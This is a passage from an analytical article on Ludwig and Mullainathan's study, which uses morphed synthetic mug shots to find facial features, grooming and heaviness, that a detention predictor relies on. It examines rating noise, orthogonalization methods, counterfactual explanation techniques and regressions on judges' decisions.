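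This suggests that the answer "well-groomed" came from the morphs. However, there were few staff, and they differed from the online subjects in experience as well as in what they saw. A cleaner control would use morphs from a predictor trained on shuffled outcomes, which have no relation to the images, and show them to the same kind of subjects. Dell and Rambachan similarly define an error rate as how often a procedure yields an apparently valid hypothesis when the data have no relation to the outcome. People who have to describe a difference will nearly always come up with something, so a procedure that accepted their answers without further checks could have a high error rate.

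Ludwig and Mullainathan also tested whether subjects' answers depended on which image pairs they saw. They took subjects who had named grooming and looked at others who had seen at most 21 of the same pairs. Of these others, 31% also named grooming, compared with 35% of all subjects. The difference is small, but the test is weak because two random selections of 50 pairs from a bank of 100 share 25 on average, so the pairs seen by the subjects being compared overlapped only slightly less than usual.

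The result is repeatable for a panel of viewers but much less so for individuals. If 40% of people name grooming, two people chosen at random will both name it only about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Repeating the study therefore requires several dozen subjects, most of whom will probably name something other than grooming.

The generator can change an irrelevant feature along with a relevant one, for example by adding a smile to every tidier face. Even complete agreement among the subjects wouldn't reveal this, because they all saw images from the same generator. Chicago Booth's summary wrongly rules out such changes by describing the two images in a pair as identical in every respect that doesn't matter for the prediction.

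### Rating real mug shots

To check the name on real photographs, Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited a separate group of 343 MTurk workers. These people rated 32,881 mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. If the first group had only imagined the difference, the ratings should have had no relation to the predictions. In the validation set, the relation was

predicted detention risk ≈ 0.335 − 0.0172 × grooming rating

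Each extra point on the grooming scale is associated with a prediction 1.72 percentage points lower. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.01 points, so an increase of one standard deviation is associated with a prediction 1.74 percentage points lower, which is 7.5% of the average detention rate.

Grooming alone accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the predictions (R² = 0.0247). Adding gender, race, skin tone, attractiveness and the other known characteristics raises the R² to 0.2361. The coefficient on grooming changes little, from −0.0172 to −0.0153, so grooming is not just a proxy for one of these characteristics. Most of the weakening occurs when ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness enter the regression, so grooming does overlap somewhat with impressions of character and looks.

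Ludwig and Mullainathan take this result as confirmation that the subjects saw what the algorithm was using. It shows that what the word describes is correlated with the predictions for real faces. The correlation doesn't establish that the predictor responds to grooming itself, or show whether grooming is correlated with judges' actual decisions.

### Noise in the ratings

The raters agreed surprisingly little. Two workers' ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Workers may have had different standards of grooming or used the scale differently, with one giving mostly sevens and another mostly fours. They may also have rushed, since each rated about 560 photographs on average.

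Averaging several ratings cancels out much of this noise. A standard formula in psychology, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings whose correlation with one another is r:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the share of variation in the average ratings that reflects real differences between photographs rather than between raters. The validation photographs average 10.8 ratings each, which gives a reliability of 0.64. The training photographs average 3.2, which gives 0.34. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 ratings per photograph.

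A single person's rating of grooming is close to useless, so "well-groomed" meets the definition of an interpretable feature only as an average over many raters. Noise in the ratings also makes the feature look less important than it is. If the raters' errors are random, a perfectly measured grooming score would have an R² of about 0.0247/0.64 = 0.039, and a one-standard-deviation difference in that score would correspond to a difference of about 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.74.

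Even with this correction, grooming can explain only part of the morphs' effect on the prediction. Moving a face from 1 to 9 on the grooming scale would lower the prediction by about 14 points (8 × 1.72), or about 21.5 points after allowing for noise. The morph in the article's main illustration spans 28 points, and it probably doesn't cover the whole grooming scale. Grooming may affect the prediction more than average for some faces, but other features almost certainly changed as well.

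### What viewers overlook

Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that people can't name a concept they don't yet understand, so the procedure could never have produced an idea as new as gravity or probability once was. A more ordinary problem is that the difference between two images may be too diffuse to describe. Li and colleagues point out that people often can't tell which attribute has changed, even in a realistic counterfactual. Some earlier methods used a heatmap to highlight the altered pixels, but this doesn't help much when the changes are noisy and spread across the image.

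People may also use a feature without knowing it. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite psychological research showing that people typically can't explain why they notice what they notice. A subject might learn to pick the right face from something about the eyes but, when asked for a reason, mention the beard. Researchers could detect this by comparing the accuracy of subjects who named grooming with that of the others, or by testing people on new pairs in which only the grooming differs.

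According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the order in which features emerge depends on both how important each one is and how noticeable it is to viewers. For example, when grooming is equal, predictions are about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women, which is seven times the difference for one standard deviation of grooming. Yet grooming was the feature that stood out to subjects, presumably because the morphs seldom changed a person's apparent gender. So neither how early people name a feature nor how many of them name it measures how much the predictor relies on it.

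### Language models as viewers

Dell and Rambachan note that a large language model, like human viewers, can name the differences between examples. In principle, models that accept images as well as text could do this for morphed faces too.

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) applies the idea to image pairs. Competency is roughly how far users can trust a vision model's answer on a particular image. The method generates a high-competency counterfactual from a low-competency image. LLaMA 3.2, a publicly available language model with 11 billion parameters, then has to explain why the original's competency is low. It does this once from the original alone and once from the pair, which isolates what the counterfactual adds. The prompt also describes the vision model's training images, so LLaMA has more background than the mug-shot subjects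 had. The design does not compare the language model with people.

The closest thing to a comparison with human work uses text instead of images. Andre and colleagues (2026) asked households to explain in their own words why they expected a certain rate of inflation, and human readers coded the answers into 479 features. Dell and Rambachan reanalyzed 2,951 of the answers with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into many features, each meant to track a single concept. They kept the 20 features that best predicted the expected inflation rate, and a language model named each one from answers where it was strong and answers where it was absent. They then measured how well each set of features predicted expectations in 589 answers they had set aside.

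| Used to predict inflation expectations | R² |
|---|---|
| Ten background variables | 0.108 |
| Background and 20 unnamed features | 0.167 |
| Background and the same 20 features as named concepts | 0.147 |
| Background and 479 hand-coded features | 0.184 |

The language model's 20 named concepts provide about half the improvement that the hand-coded features do. Many match categories that the human readers had used, such as energy prices and government spending. Others are new, such as complaints about government "giveaways" and answers that blame President Biden by a nickname.

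The table also shows that the unnamed features raise the R² by 0.059 and the named ones by 0.039, so about a third of the gain is lost when features become phrases. Some of this loss may come from scoring the answers for each concept rather than from the naming itself, and with 589 answers the size of the gap is uncertain. Some information is presumably also lost when a pattern in a face becomes the word "well-groomed".

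Language models make it easy to generate hypotheses, which increases the risk of finding patterns by chance. Dell and Rambachan cite a 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues in which a language model pipeline proposed 3,296 hypotheses. Only 13 remained after a statistical correction for the number of tests.

Agreement among a language model's answers is also weaker evidence than agreement among people. Fifty-four answers from the same model all reflect the same training, so they are closer to one person answering 54 times than to 54 independent viewers. Recent training text may also include discussion of the mug-shot study, so a model could answer "well-groomed" without learning anything from the images. Dell and Rambachan expect that people and language models will sometimes name different features in the same examples, but report that researchers have done little to compare the two systematically.

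## Finding further features by holding the first one fixed

Grooming accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the detention predictions, so after one round most of what the predictor relies on is still unnamed. Showing people more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help much, because differences in grooming would distract them again. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore made orthogonalized morphs, in which the prediction changes while an already named feature stays fixed.

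### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

A small step in latent space that is orthogonal (perpendicular) to a feature's gradient leaves that feature unchanged, to a first approximation.

In statistics, two features are orthogonal if they are uncorrelated across a set of images. If grooming and heaviness are uncorrelated, well-groomed faces are no heavier on average than scruffy ones.

Two features are different to a viewer if, after seeing both change, they would describe them in different words and could imagine one without the other.

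Grey hair and wrinkles can be independent in one of these senses but not in another. A generator might control them with two separate code numbers, which makes their directions perpendicular. In real photographs they are strongly correlated, because both come with age. Viewers may treat them as two features or as one, since some would report grey hair and others would just say "older". Beards and wide jaws could show the opposite pattern. Everyone has separate words for them, and they might be uncorrelated in the photographs, but a generator could easily change both in one movement because a beard covers the jaw.

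The geometric and statistical meanings coincide when the codes follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction and both features are linear functions of the code. The correlation between the features then equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients, so uncorrelated features have perpendicular gradients. Real generators only approximate this case, and no formula links either meaning to what people see. Bender and Morik edit images along the directions of greatest variation, which are perpendicular. If the codes are centred on zero, the positions along these directions are also uncorrelated, but the two researchers warn that the directions aren't guaranteed to represent meaningful concepts.

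### Subtracting the known feature from the gradient

The most direct way to hold a feature fixed uses the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard method for making one direction perpendicular to another. Let g_m be the latent gradient of the prediction and g_h the latent gradient of the known feature. The new direction is

g⊥ = g_m − (g_m·g_h / g_h·g_h) g_h

The subtracted term is the part of g_m that points along g_h. What remains is perpendicular to g_h.

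For example, let g_m = (0.6, 0.8) and g_h = (1, 0), so that only the first code number affects the known feature. The fraction is 0.6, and

g⊥ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

A step of length 1 along the original gradient raises the prediction by 1 and the known feature by 0.6. An equal step along g⊥ raises the prediction by 0.8 and does not change the known feature, so the path to the same prediction is 25% longer. If the two gradients were almost parallel, with g_m = (0.99, 0.14), the path would be about seven times as long, and the search would be more likely to end at an unrealistic face.

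InterFaceGAN, a face-editing method that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same subtraction for conditional editing. It fits one direction in latent space to each labelled attribute, such as age or eyeglasses. To age a face without adding glasses, it subtracts from the age direction the part that points along the glasses direction. Both attributes need names and labels in advance. A search for new features replaces one labelled direction with the gradient of the prediction, and recalculates both gradients at every step because they change from face to face.

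### Why small errors build up

Ludwig and Mullainathan call this procedure the most straightforward in principle, but they decided against it. It needs the gradient of grooming at every synthetic face along the way, and nobody has rated those faces. To use human ratings, they would have to generate several candidate faces at each step, have people rate them, and keep one whose grooming had not changed. Each step would have to wait for the previous step's ratings, and a single morph takes hundreds of steps.

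The alternative is to use a model that predicts the ratings. Such models identify race and whether someone is above the median age almost perfectly, but the grooming model's predictions are off by an average of 0.63 points on the nine-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, guessing the average rating for every face would be off by an average of about 0.8 points.

An error in the predicted ratings tilts the estimate of g_h. Suppose the estimate is off by 10 degrees, at (0.985, 0.174) instead of (1, 0). The subtraction then gives

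(0.6, 0.8) − 0.730 × (0.985, 0.174) = (−0.119, 0.673)

This direction has a length of 0.684, so a step of length 1 along it lowers the known feature by 0.119/0.684, or about 0.17, which is the sine of its 10-degree tilt. A 10-degree tilt the other way would raise the feature by the same amount.

The total drift depends on whether the errors point the same way. A morph of 300 steps, each of length 0.01, covers a distance of 3. If every step has the same tilt, the known feature drifts by 0.52. If each step tilts one way or the other at random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical drift is about 0.03.

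The economists expect the errors not to cancel, because the morph moves towards higher predicted detention, which is correlated with grooming. The example supports this expectation. The loop multiplies g⊥ by a step size η without first scaling it to length 1. The feature changes by −0.119η when the tilt is in one direction and by +0.155η when it is in the other. The average change is +0.018η, which is in the direction that raises the prediction.

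The subtraction removes only the part of grooming that the rating model detects, so a morph can still raise the prediction by changing any part the rating model misses. If the rating model detected beards but not unwashed hair, for instance, a morph with "fixed" grooming could give people unwashed hair.

### Retraining on matched pairs

The economists changed the predictor's training data instead:

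1. Have people rate the training photographs for grooming and skin tone. (The economists also held skin tone fixed because it is correlated with grooming.)
2. For each detained defendant, find a released defendant with the same values for both features.
3. Train a new detention predictor on these pairs alone.
4. Morph synthetic faces along the new predictor's latent gradient.
5. Show the resulting pairs to people and ask them to describe the difference.

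In the matched photographs, half of the people at every level of grooming are detained and half are released. This means grooming alone no longer helps predict the outcome, and the loop doesn't require a measure of how well-groomed a synthetic face is.

The new predictor may still respond to grooming in combination with other features. Suppose heaviness predicts the outcome in the matched pairs and has a correlation of 0.5 with grooming. If both features have the same spread, the best linear predictor gives grooming a weight half as large as that of heaviness, with the opposite sign. This negative weight is useful. In the special case where correlations equal cosines, the gradients could be (1, 0) for grooming and (0.5, 0.866) for heaviness, and the predictor's gradient is proportional to

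(0.5, 0.866) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.866)

Moving towards a heavier face would also improve the grooming, and the negative weight cancels that change. Under these ideal conditions, matching produces the same direction as Gram–Schmidt but doesn't need a gradient for grooming.

Because real conditions aren't ideal, Ludwig and Mullainathan added a correction, described in an appendix to their 2023 working paper. After the loop produces the low-risk code z− and the high-risk code z+, they try random codes around z+ until they find one whose predicted risk matches z+ and whose predicted grooming and skin tone match z−, to within 0.001. This brings back the predicted ratings they had wanted to avoid. Because the predictions are used only once, at the end, their errors can't accumulate over hundreds of steps, but agreement to 0.001 means little when the model's average error is 0.63.

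The correction may also change features unrelated to the prediction. It adds random noise to each of the 512 numbers in the code, with a standard deviation of one-tenth of the distance between z− and z+. Such a jump typically covers √512/10, or about 2.3, times that distance. If the appendix describes the search exactly, the correction moves the code farther than the morph did.

The appendix also includes pseudocode that orthogonalizes the gradient of the prediction against the gradient of a known feature. The economists reject this procedure in the main text, so it is not entirely clear how they made the final pairs.

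### The second round

The predictions for the new morphs ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 28 in the main illustration from the first round. In log-odds, however, the changes are almost the same size, at 1.59 for the new morphs and 1.54 for the earlier illustration. The highest prediction, 0.27, is below the upper threshold of 0.35 in the formal definition of a counterfactual pair.

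Ludwig and Mullainathan showed 50 of these pairs to each of 52 subjects. Common words in the descriptions included "big", "wider", "rounded", "jaw" and "head". Research assistants sorted the comments and found that about 22% referred to a heavy or full face. In the first round, nearly 40% of subjects had named grooming. Agreement was probably weaker in the second round, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because one is a share of comments and the other a share of subjects.

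Separate raters then scored the real validation photographs for heaviness on the nine-point scale. The relation to the original predictor's output was

predicted detention risk ≈ 0.349 − 0.0182 × heaviness rating

Faces rated as heavier have lower predicted risk. An increase of one standard deviation (1.19 points) in the heaviness rating is associated with a 2.17 percentage point drop in predicted risk, or 9.3% of the average detention rate. The coefficient is −0.0182 both before and after controlling for grooming, gender, age, race, skin tone and the other known features, so heaviness is not a proxy for any of them.

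| Features used to account for the predictions | R² |
|---|---|
| Grooming | 0.0247 |
| Heaviness | 0.0384 |
| Grooming and heaviness | 0.0603 |
| Grooming, heaviness and gender | 0.2579 |
| Grooming, heaviness and all known features | 0.2727 |

Heaviness, the second feature found, explains more than 1.5 times as much variance as grooming, the first. So a low R² for the first feature is no reason to expect later rounds to find only weaker ones.

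Ratings of heaviness and grooming are nearly uncorrelated. Their joint R² of 0.0603 is close to the sum of their separate values, 0.0631, which implies a correlation of only about 0.05. The two features also look clearly different to a viewer. But the low correlation was measured in real mug shots, so it doesn't establish that grooming stayed fixed in the synthetic pairs. The two features might have been just as uncorrelated if the matching had failed completely.

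### Did grooming stay fixed?

The economists concede that some of the new pairs show subtle differences in grooming and perhaps in age. Noise in the ratings makes this likely. Suppose a detained and a released defendant have the same average rating. If detained people are less well-groomed on the whole, the detained person in this pair is probably less well-groomed too, and got the same rating by luck. With random rating errors, matching on ratings of reliability λ leaves

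remaining difference = (1 − λ) × original difference

For the training photographs, λ is only about 0.34, so if the economists matched people on their average ratings, about two-thirds of the real difference in grooming between detained and released defendants remained. With 10.8 ratings per photograph, as in the validation set, about a third of the difference would have remained, and with 25 ratings, a fifth.

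The new predictor could therefore still have gained accuracy by using grooming, and grooming may have stayed fixed largely because of the random search at the end. Ratings of the finished pairs would have measured how well grooming was held fixed. Ten ratings for each image in a bank of 100 pairs would cost about $100 at five cents per image, the lower of the raters' two usual rates.

A remaining difference in grooming would weaken the claim that the pairs were orthogonal more than it would weaken the evidence for the new feature. It would most likely lead some subjects to name grooming again. It could not easily explain why ratings of heaviness in real photographs correlate with the predictions, because the correlation is almost as strong after controlling for grooming (the coefficient changes from −0.0182 to −0.0175).

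### How many rounds are possible?

Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two rounds but argue that the procedure could continue as long as some of the variation in the predictions remains unexplained. Together, the named and known features explain about 27% of that variation. Gender accounts for most of this, raising the explained share from 6.03% to 25.79%. The known features alone explain 22.3%, so the two discoveries, grooming and heaviness, add about five percentage points.

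Features that could still be named account for only part of the other 73%. Some of it is the predictor's own error. Noise in the ratings also makes the named features appear less important than they are, and some patterns may be impossible to put into words. But there is still something left to find. When the economists used all the named and known features to predict the judges' actual decisions, they got an R² of 0.0218, and adding the face predictor's output raised it to 0.0387.

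The supply of matching photographs may run out first. Only about 5,300 of the 22,696 defendants in the training set were detained, so pairing each with a different released defendant yields at most about 10,600 photographs. Even in the second round, the new predictor was trained on less than half of the original data.

Every additional feature makes it harder to find a partner. With nine levels per feature, two features have 81 combinations, so the roughly 17,400 released defendants average 215 per combination.

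| Features held fixed | Possible combinations | Released defendants per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 215 |
| 3 | 729 | 24 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 0.3 |

The second round already held two features fixed, so the fifth would have to hold five. People with average ratings would have many possible partners, while people with unusual combinations of ratings would have few. Looser matching would help, but the known features would then vary more between partners. The economists leave open how many rounds are possible.

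A statistician could avoid the shortage by matching on a single number, the probability of detention implied by all the named features together. Two people with the same probability may differ in grooming and heaviness, but across many pairs these differences should balance out. In a footnote to their working paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest another option: subtracting the known feature's contribution from the outcome and applying the procedure to what is left. This would use every photograph, but if the researchers subtracted a straight-line relationship and the true one was curved, part of that contribution would remain. Both approaches would still depend on noisy ratings.

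Holding features fixed can also hide other features a researcher wants to find. A feature closely tied to skin tone had little chance of emerging in the second round, because its link to the outcome would have largely disappeared in the matched pairs. The economists could have held gender, race and the facial traits known from psychology fixed from the start, which would have favoured new discoveries. They chose not to, partly because they wanted to see whether the known features would emerge from the predictor on their own.

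### Looking for several changes at once

Other methods look for several ways to change a prediction without needing people to name the first. DiVE, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for several counterfactuals of the same image together and penalises changes that point in similar directions in latent space. This penalty pushes the changes towards being orthogonal in the geometric sense, but whether they look different to people depends on how well the latent space separates visible properties.

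Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), the 2025 method by Bender and colleagues, produces counterfactuals one after another. After the first, it blocks the changes already made, so the next search has to take a different direction. It does this in both the latent code and the pixels, where it restores parts of the original image. For example, if a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second has to keep the bow tie and might remove the hat.

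To measure how different two counterfactuals of the same image are, the researchers list how much each one changes a set of known attributes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, and calculate

diversity = 1 − cosine of the angle between Δ₁ and Δ₂

The score is 0% if both counterfactuals change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 100% if the changes are perpendicular. The methods compared with SCE have no way to hold the first feature fixed, so their counterfactuals differ only because of random noise in the search.

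| Classifier | SCE | DiME | FastDiME (a faster version of DiME) | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 72.9% | 42.4% | 38.8% | 19.2% |
| Blond hair | 75.5% | 51.9% | 39.2% | 46.6% |
| Tumour in tissue images | 33.6% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| Brightness of a square (artificial images) | 95.5% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

On the artificial images, turning off the lock reduced SCE's diversity from 95.5% to 7.4%. Turning off the mechanisms that limit each edit to a few changes reduced it to 6.5% even with the lock on, because a first counterfactual that changes everything leaves little for a second one to change.

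High diversity doesn't guarantee that the changes are useful to a viewer. For one smiling face, SCE found two ways to lower the prediction. One covered the smile with heavy makeup, and the other outlined the face in black without touching the smile. The black outline looks more like a weakness of the classifier than a feature of smiling. The results for blond hair were more informative. One counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with gender, which showed that the classifier relied on gender as well as hair.

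Locking pixels this way needs no names or ratings, so it avoids the noise that weakened the mug-shot matching. But it holds fixed everything the previous counterfactual changed, including accidental changes, whereas matching holds fixed one property that people have identified. It could also block related discoveries. If the first change to a mug shot removed a beard, locking that region might prevent the next change from widening the jaw, which would make heaviness harder to find. In practice, SCE usually produces only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. It then groups similar changes from the whole collection and ranks the groups, which helps a viewer find recurring patterns.

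Bender and Morik's disentangled diffusion autoencoder makes a separate counterfactual for each of its directions, so it is not limited to one or two. If labels for named attributes exist, the method can rotate the directions to match those attributes as closely as possible while keeping the directions perpendicular. Otherwise it uses the directions of greatest variation.

Bender and Morik compared the two choices on the artificial squares by using the counterfactuals to correct a faulty classifier. The directions fitted to the true properties closed 82.6% of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the directions of greatest variation. The small difference is encouraging for anyone without labels, but the image model in this test had been trained on those same properties, and someone searching for unknown features in faces could not assume that.

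Oueslati and colleagues' concept switches could also hold grooming fixed, but only after someone had named grooming and labelled it in the training images.

| Method | What keeps the changes distinct | Needs a named feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt, InterFaceGAN | Perpendicular directions in latent space | Yes |
| Matched-pair retraining | An outcome uncorrelated with the known feature | Yes |
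| DiVE | A penalty on similar latent directions | No |
| SCE | A lock on earlier changes | No |
| Disentangled diffusion autoencoder | A fixed set of perpendicular directions | No |

Only the mug-shot study had people name what they saw before searching for the next feature. Bender and colleagues tested whether the counterfactuals help to correct a classifier, but they used a simulated viewer that had been given the true features instead of a person. Such a viewer can detect a known flaw in a classifier, but it can't show whether people would see two changes as distinct or be able to name either one.

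## Whether a named feature belongs to the predictor, the generator or the world

When viewers say that one face in a pair is better groomed than the other, they are describing two synthetic images. A researcher usually wants to claim more than that. One possible claim is that the predictor uses grooming, so its output would change if only the grooming in the image changed. Another is that grooming is correlated with the outcome, meaning that judges detain well-groomed defendants less often. A third is that grooming affects the outcome, so the same judge would be less likely to jail the same defendant after a shave and a haircut.

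Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The predictor uses grooming | Its output changes when someone alters the grooming in an image and nothing else |
| Grooming goes with detention | Ratings of grooming are correlated with judges' decisions in cases kept out of training |
| Grooming causes release | Judges decide differently when chance determines how well-groomed a defendant looks |

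A feature can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A predictor may use a chance pattern that doesn't hold in new cases, and it may fail to use a feature that correlates with the outcome. A true cause can also show no correlation with the outcome in the raw data because another factor offsets its effect. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure would miss such a cause.

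### Glasses and age

Entanglement, the tendency of one movement in latent space to change several visible properties at once, can put a feature into a morph that the predictor ignores. Suppose a generator learned from photographs in which older people wear glasses more often, so that moving towards older faces in its latent space also adds glasses. A researcher morphs a young face without glasses until the prediction rises from 20% to 40%, and gets an older face with glasses. Three quite different predictors could have led to this pair:

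| The predictor responds to | Younger, no glasses | Younger, glasses | Older, no glasses | Older, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Glasses only | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Both equally | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The morphed pair contains only the faces in the outer columns, where all three predictors agree. Viewers would probably mention the glasses, which are easy to spot, but they would be wrong if the predictor responds only to age.

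Asking other people to rate real photographs, as the mug-shot study did, would not catch this mistake. Older people in the photographs wear glasses more often, so glasses are associated with a higher prediction even if the predictor doesn't use them. Suppose age and glasses have a correlation of 0.5, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction equals age. A regression of the prediction on glasses alone gives a coefficient of 0.5. A researcher can control for age only after thinking of it, and the result then depends on how well age is measured. Adding a perfect measure reduces the coefficient to zero, but adding one with a reliability of 0.64, the figure for the grooming ratings in the validation set, reduces it only to 0.21.

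The ratings do guard against quirks of the generator. If glasses and age were linked only in latent space, and not in real photographs, ratings of glasses would be unrelated to the predictions. Grooming and heaviness both passed this check, so they are not just artifacts of the generator. They could still accompany something else in real faces that the predictor responds to.

Only the inner columns of the table can separate the predictors. To test glasses, a researcher could photograph the same young person with and without them and compare the predictions. To test grooming, the researcher could photograph volunteers before and after a haircut and shave, with the same lighting and grey background as the mug shots.

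Alipour and colleagues express this kind of test as two probabilities. Let a mean that an image has the feature and y that it receives the favourable label, with a′ and y′ for the opposites:

necessity = P(label becomes y′ if the feature is removed | a, y)

sufficiency = P(label becomes y if the feature is added | a′, y′)

Necessity is calculated for images that have both the feature and the label, and sufficiency for images that have neither.

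These scores can be wrong if the edit changes more than the named feature. Suppose the age-only predictor labels a face "high" when its prediction is above 30%. Removing only the glasses from older faces changes no labels, so the necessity of glasses is 0. But if the generator also makes each face younger when it removes the glasses, the prediction drops to 20%, every label changes, and the necessity is 1, the highest possible value, even though the predictor ignores glasses. In Alipour and colleagues' illustration, changing one attribute of a face changes others too. They present this as a strength because it keeps the images realistic and takes account of attributes that occur together, but it is a weakness if the aim is to find out what the classifier uses.

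The attribute scores in Goldwasser and Hooker have a similar limit, because they measure what the morph changed, which may include things the predictor never used. Glasses, for example, would get the same high score under all three predictors in the table. But Goldwasser and Hooker treat the scores, averaged over many images, as a summary of the features that drive a model's predictions.

### Features the generator cannot draw

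An incomplete generator causes the opposite error: it hides a feature the predictor uses. Suppose neck tattoos raise the predicted risk of detention, but the generator never learned to draw them. No small change in the latent code adds a tattoo, so the latent gradient contains no information about tattoos, however strongly the predictor responds to them. The loop still reaches its threshold by changing other features, and viewers name those instead.

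Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that their generator's expressiveness limits how complete their morphs can be. Many real mug shots had no close counterpart among the images it could generate. Such gaps can matter a great deal. For example, StylEx flipped the classifier's decision on far fewer leaf images when its generator had not learned from the classifier.

A researcher can look for missing features by rebuilding real photographs with the generator and comparing the predictions for each original and its copy. If a photograph of a tattooed man gets a prediction of 40% and its copy, without the tattoo, gets 25%, the generator has lost something that affects the prediction. The average gap over many photographs would indicate how much of the predictor's behaviour the morphs can't show. The economists morphed random synthetic faces, so their procedure doesn't produce this comparison automatically.

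A morph can also bring out a feature that no judge ever saw. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of localities that differ both in their detention rates and in the background of their mug shots. The predictor would use the background because it correlates with detention, but changing it would not affect any judge's decision. The website Calling Bullshit describes a similar flaw in a study that tried to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The non-criminals' pictures came from websites where people presumably wanted to look good, while the criminals' were ID photographs, so a model could separate the two groups by recognising the type of photograph. The Mecklenburg data do not have this problem, since every picture comes from the same sheriff's office and has the same kind of background.

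### Testing with a planted cue

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the predictor really uses, is hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers can get around this by planting a cue:

1. Add a mark, such as a slightly warmer tint, to most of the photographs with one outcome and to few of the others.
2. Train a predictor on these photographs. Add and remove the tint in new photographs to confirm that the predictor relies on it.
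3. Train the generator on the tinted photographs too, and make morphed pairs.
4. Have people describe the pairs. Count how many mention the tint, and how many mention something the predictor ignores.
5. Repeat the test with a predictor trained on untinted photographs, to find out how often people mention a tint anyway.

No one appears to have published such a test of the complete mug-shot procedure, in which people name the cue. Bender and Morik's experiment on artificial squares comes fairly close. They knew what was wrong with their classifier, and correcting it with counterfactuals closed most of the gap to perfect accuracy. The counterfactuals must therefore have contained much of the relevant information, but the result doesn't show that a person would have put it into words.

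The economists' trial run with age showed that people can recognise and name what a set of morphs has in common, but it didn't show whether the predictor used the feature they named. Nobody knew which signs of age the predictor relied on, so a viewer who mentioned grey hair could have been describing something the generator added along with the wrinkles.

A planted cue would also have to be weak for the test to be fair. A tint that allowed near-perfect predictions would dominate every morph, whereas the detention predictor is far less accurate and probably relies on many small cues.

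### Judges' actual decisions

Grooming and heaviness are correlated with the predictions, but the predictor makes mistakes, and the two features could in principle be correlated only with those mistakes. The economists therefore ran regressions of the actual decisions in the 9,604 validation cases on the ratings. The coefficients below give the change in the detention rate, in percentage points, for each extra point on the nine-point scale:

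| Included in the regression | Heaviness | Grooming | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviness | −2.34 | – | 0.0042 |
| Grooming | – | −1.98 | 0.0021 |
| Both | −2.26 | −1.85 | 0.0061 |
| Both, known features and online subjects' guesses | −2.18 | −1.00 | 0.0218 |
| All of these and the predictor's output | −1.11 | −0.22 | 0.0387 |

Taken separately, a one-standard-deviation increase in heaviness is associated with a detention rate 2.8 percentage points lower (12.0% of the average rate), and the same increase in grooming with a rate 2.0 points lower (8.9% of the average).

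The evidence for heaviness is solid, since adding the known features to the regression hardly changes its coefficient. The coefficient for grooming falls by about half, to −1.00 with a standard error of 0.51, just short of significance at the 5% level. In the regressions on the predictions, adding the known features barely changed the grooming coefficient. The evidence that grooming correlates with the predictor's output is therefore stronger than the evidence that it independently correlates with what judges do.

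When the regression includes the predictor's output (last row of the table), grooming has almost no further relation to the decisions, while heaviness keeps about half of its coefficient. Human ratings of heaviness therefore contain information about judges' decisions that the predictor missed. The morphs led people to a feature that matters more in the courtroom data than in the predictor used to find it.

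The two features reduce the squared error in predicting a decision by about 0.6% (R² = 0.0061). Ludwig and Mullainathan answer the objection that this is too weak to matter by arguing that judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything visible in a face. The known features, the guesses and the two new features together have an R² of only 0.0218, and the new features alone reach 28% of that. Ludwig and Mullainathan also compare the top and bottom quarters of the ratings. Detention rates differ by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness, more than the 4.8-point difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

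This last comparison overstates the relative strength of the new features, because it compares the two extremes of a scale with a division of all defendants by whether the charge was violent. Violent charges make up 34.3% of the cases, so a difference of 4.8 points between the groups amounts to about 2.3 points per standard deviation, which is between the figures for grooming (2.0) and heaviness (2.8). The two features are therefore associated with detention about as strongly as a violent charge is, which is still a notable result.

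### How new the features are

A feature can be real but already known, so the economists first measured how much of the variation in the predictor's output they could explain with features from earlier research. Together with people's guesses, these features explain 22.3% of the variation. Gender alone explains 19.5%. Age, race and skin tone add less than one percentage point, and ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness add about 1.6 points.

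The predictor still helped to explain real decisions after the known features were added to the regression, which suggests that the unexplained 78% is not merely error. A prediction ten percentage points higher goes with a detention rate 7.0 points higher without these controls and 6.2 points higher with them.

No list of known features can be complete, so the economists also controlled for the guesses of online subjects who were paid to pick the detained defendant in pairs of real mug shots. These guesses should reflect anything people sense about a face, including signs of poverty or drug use that they couldn't put into words. On their own, the guesses explain little of the variation in judges' decisions (R² = 0.0025). But they are noisy, and as the example of age and glasses showed, a noisy control removes only part of what it stands for. A feature that many people already sense could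 therefore still look new after this control.

The 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society provided a tougher test because they know the courts. Before seeing any photographs, they were asked how judges decide. They mentioned prior records, judges' misunderstandings of the law, and judges' failure to appreciate the social circumstances behind a criminal record. They then made 360 forecasts in total about pairs of real defendants of the same gender and race, one detained and one released.

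| Used to explain the decisions in these cases | R² |
|---|---|
| Practitioners' forecasts | 0.0165 |
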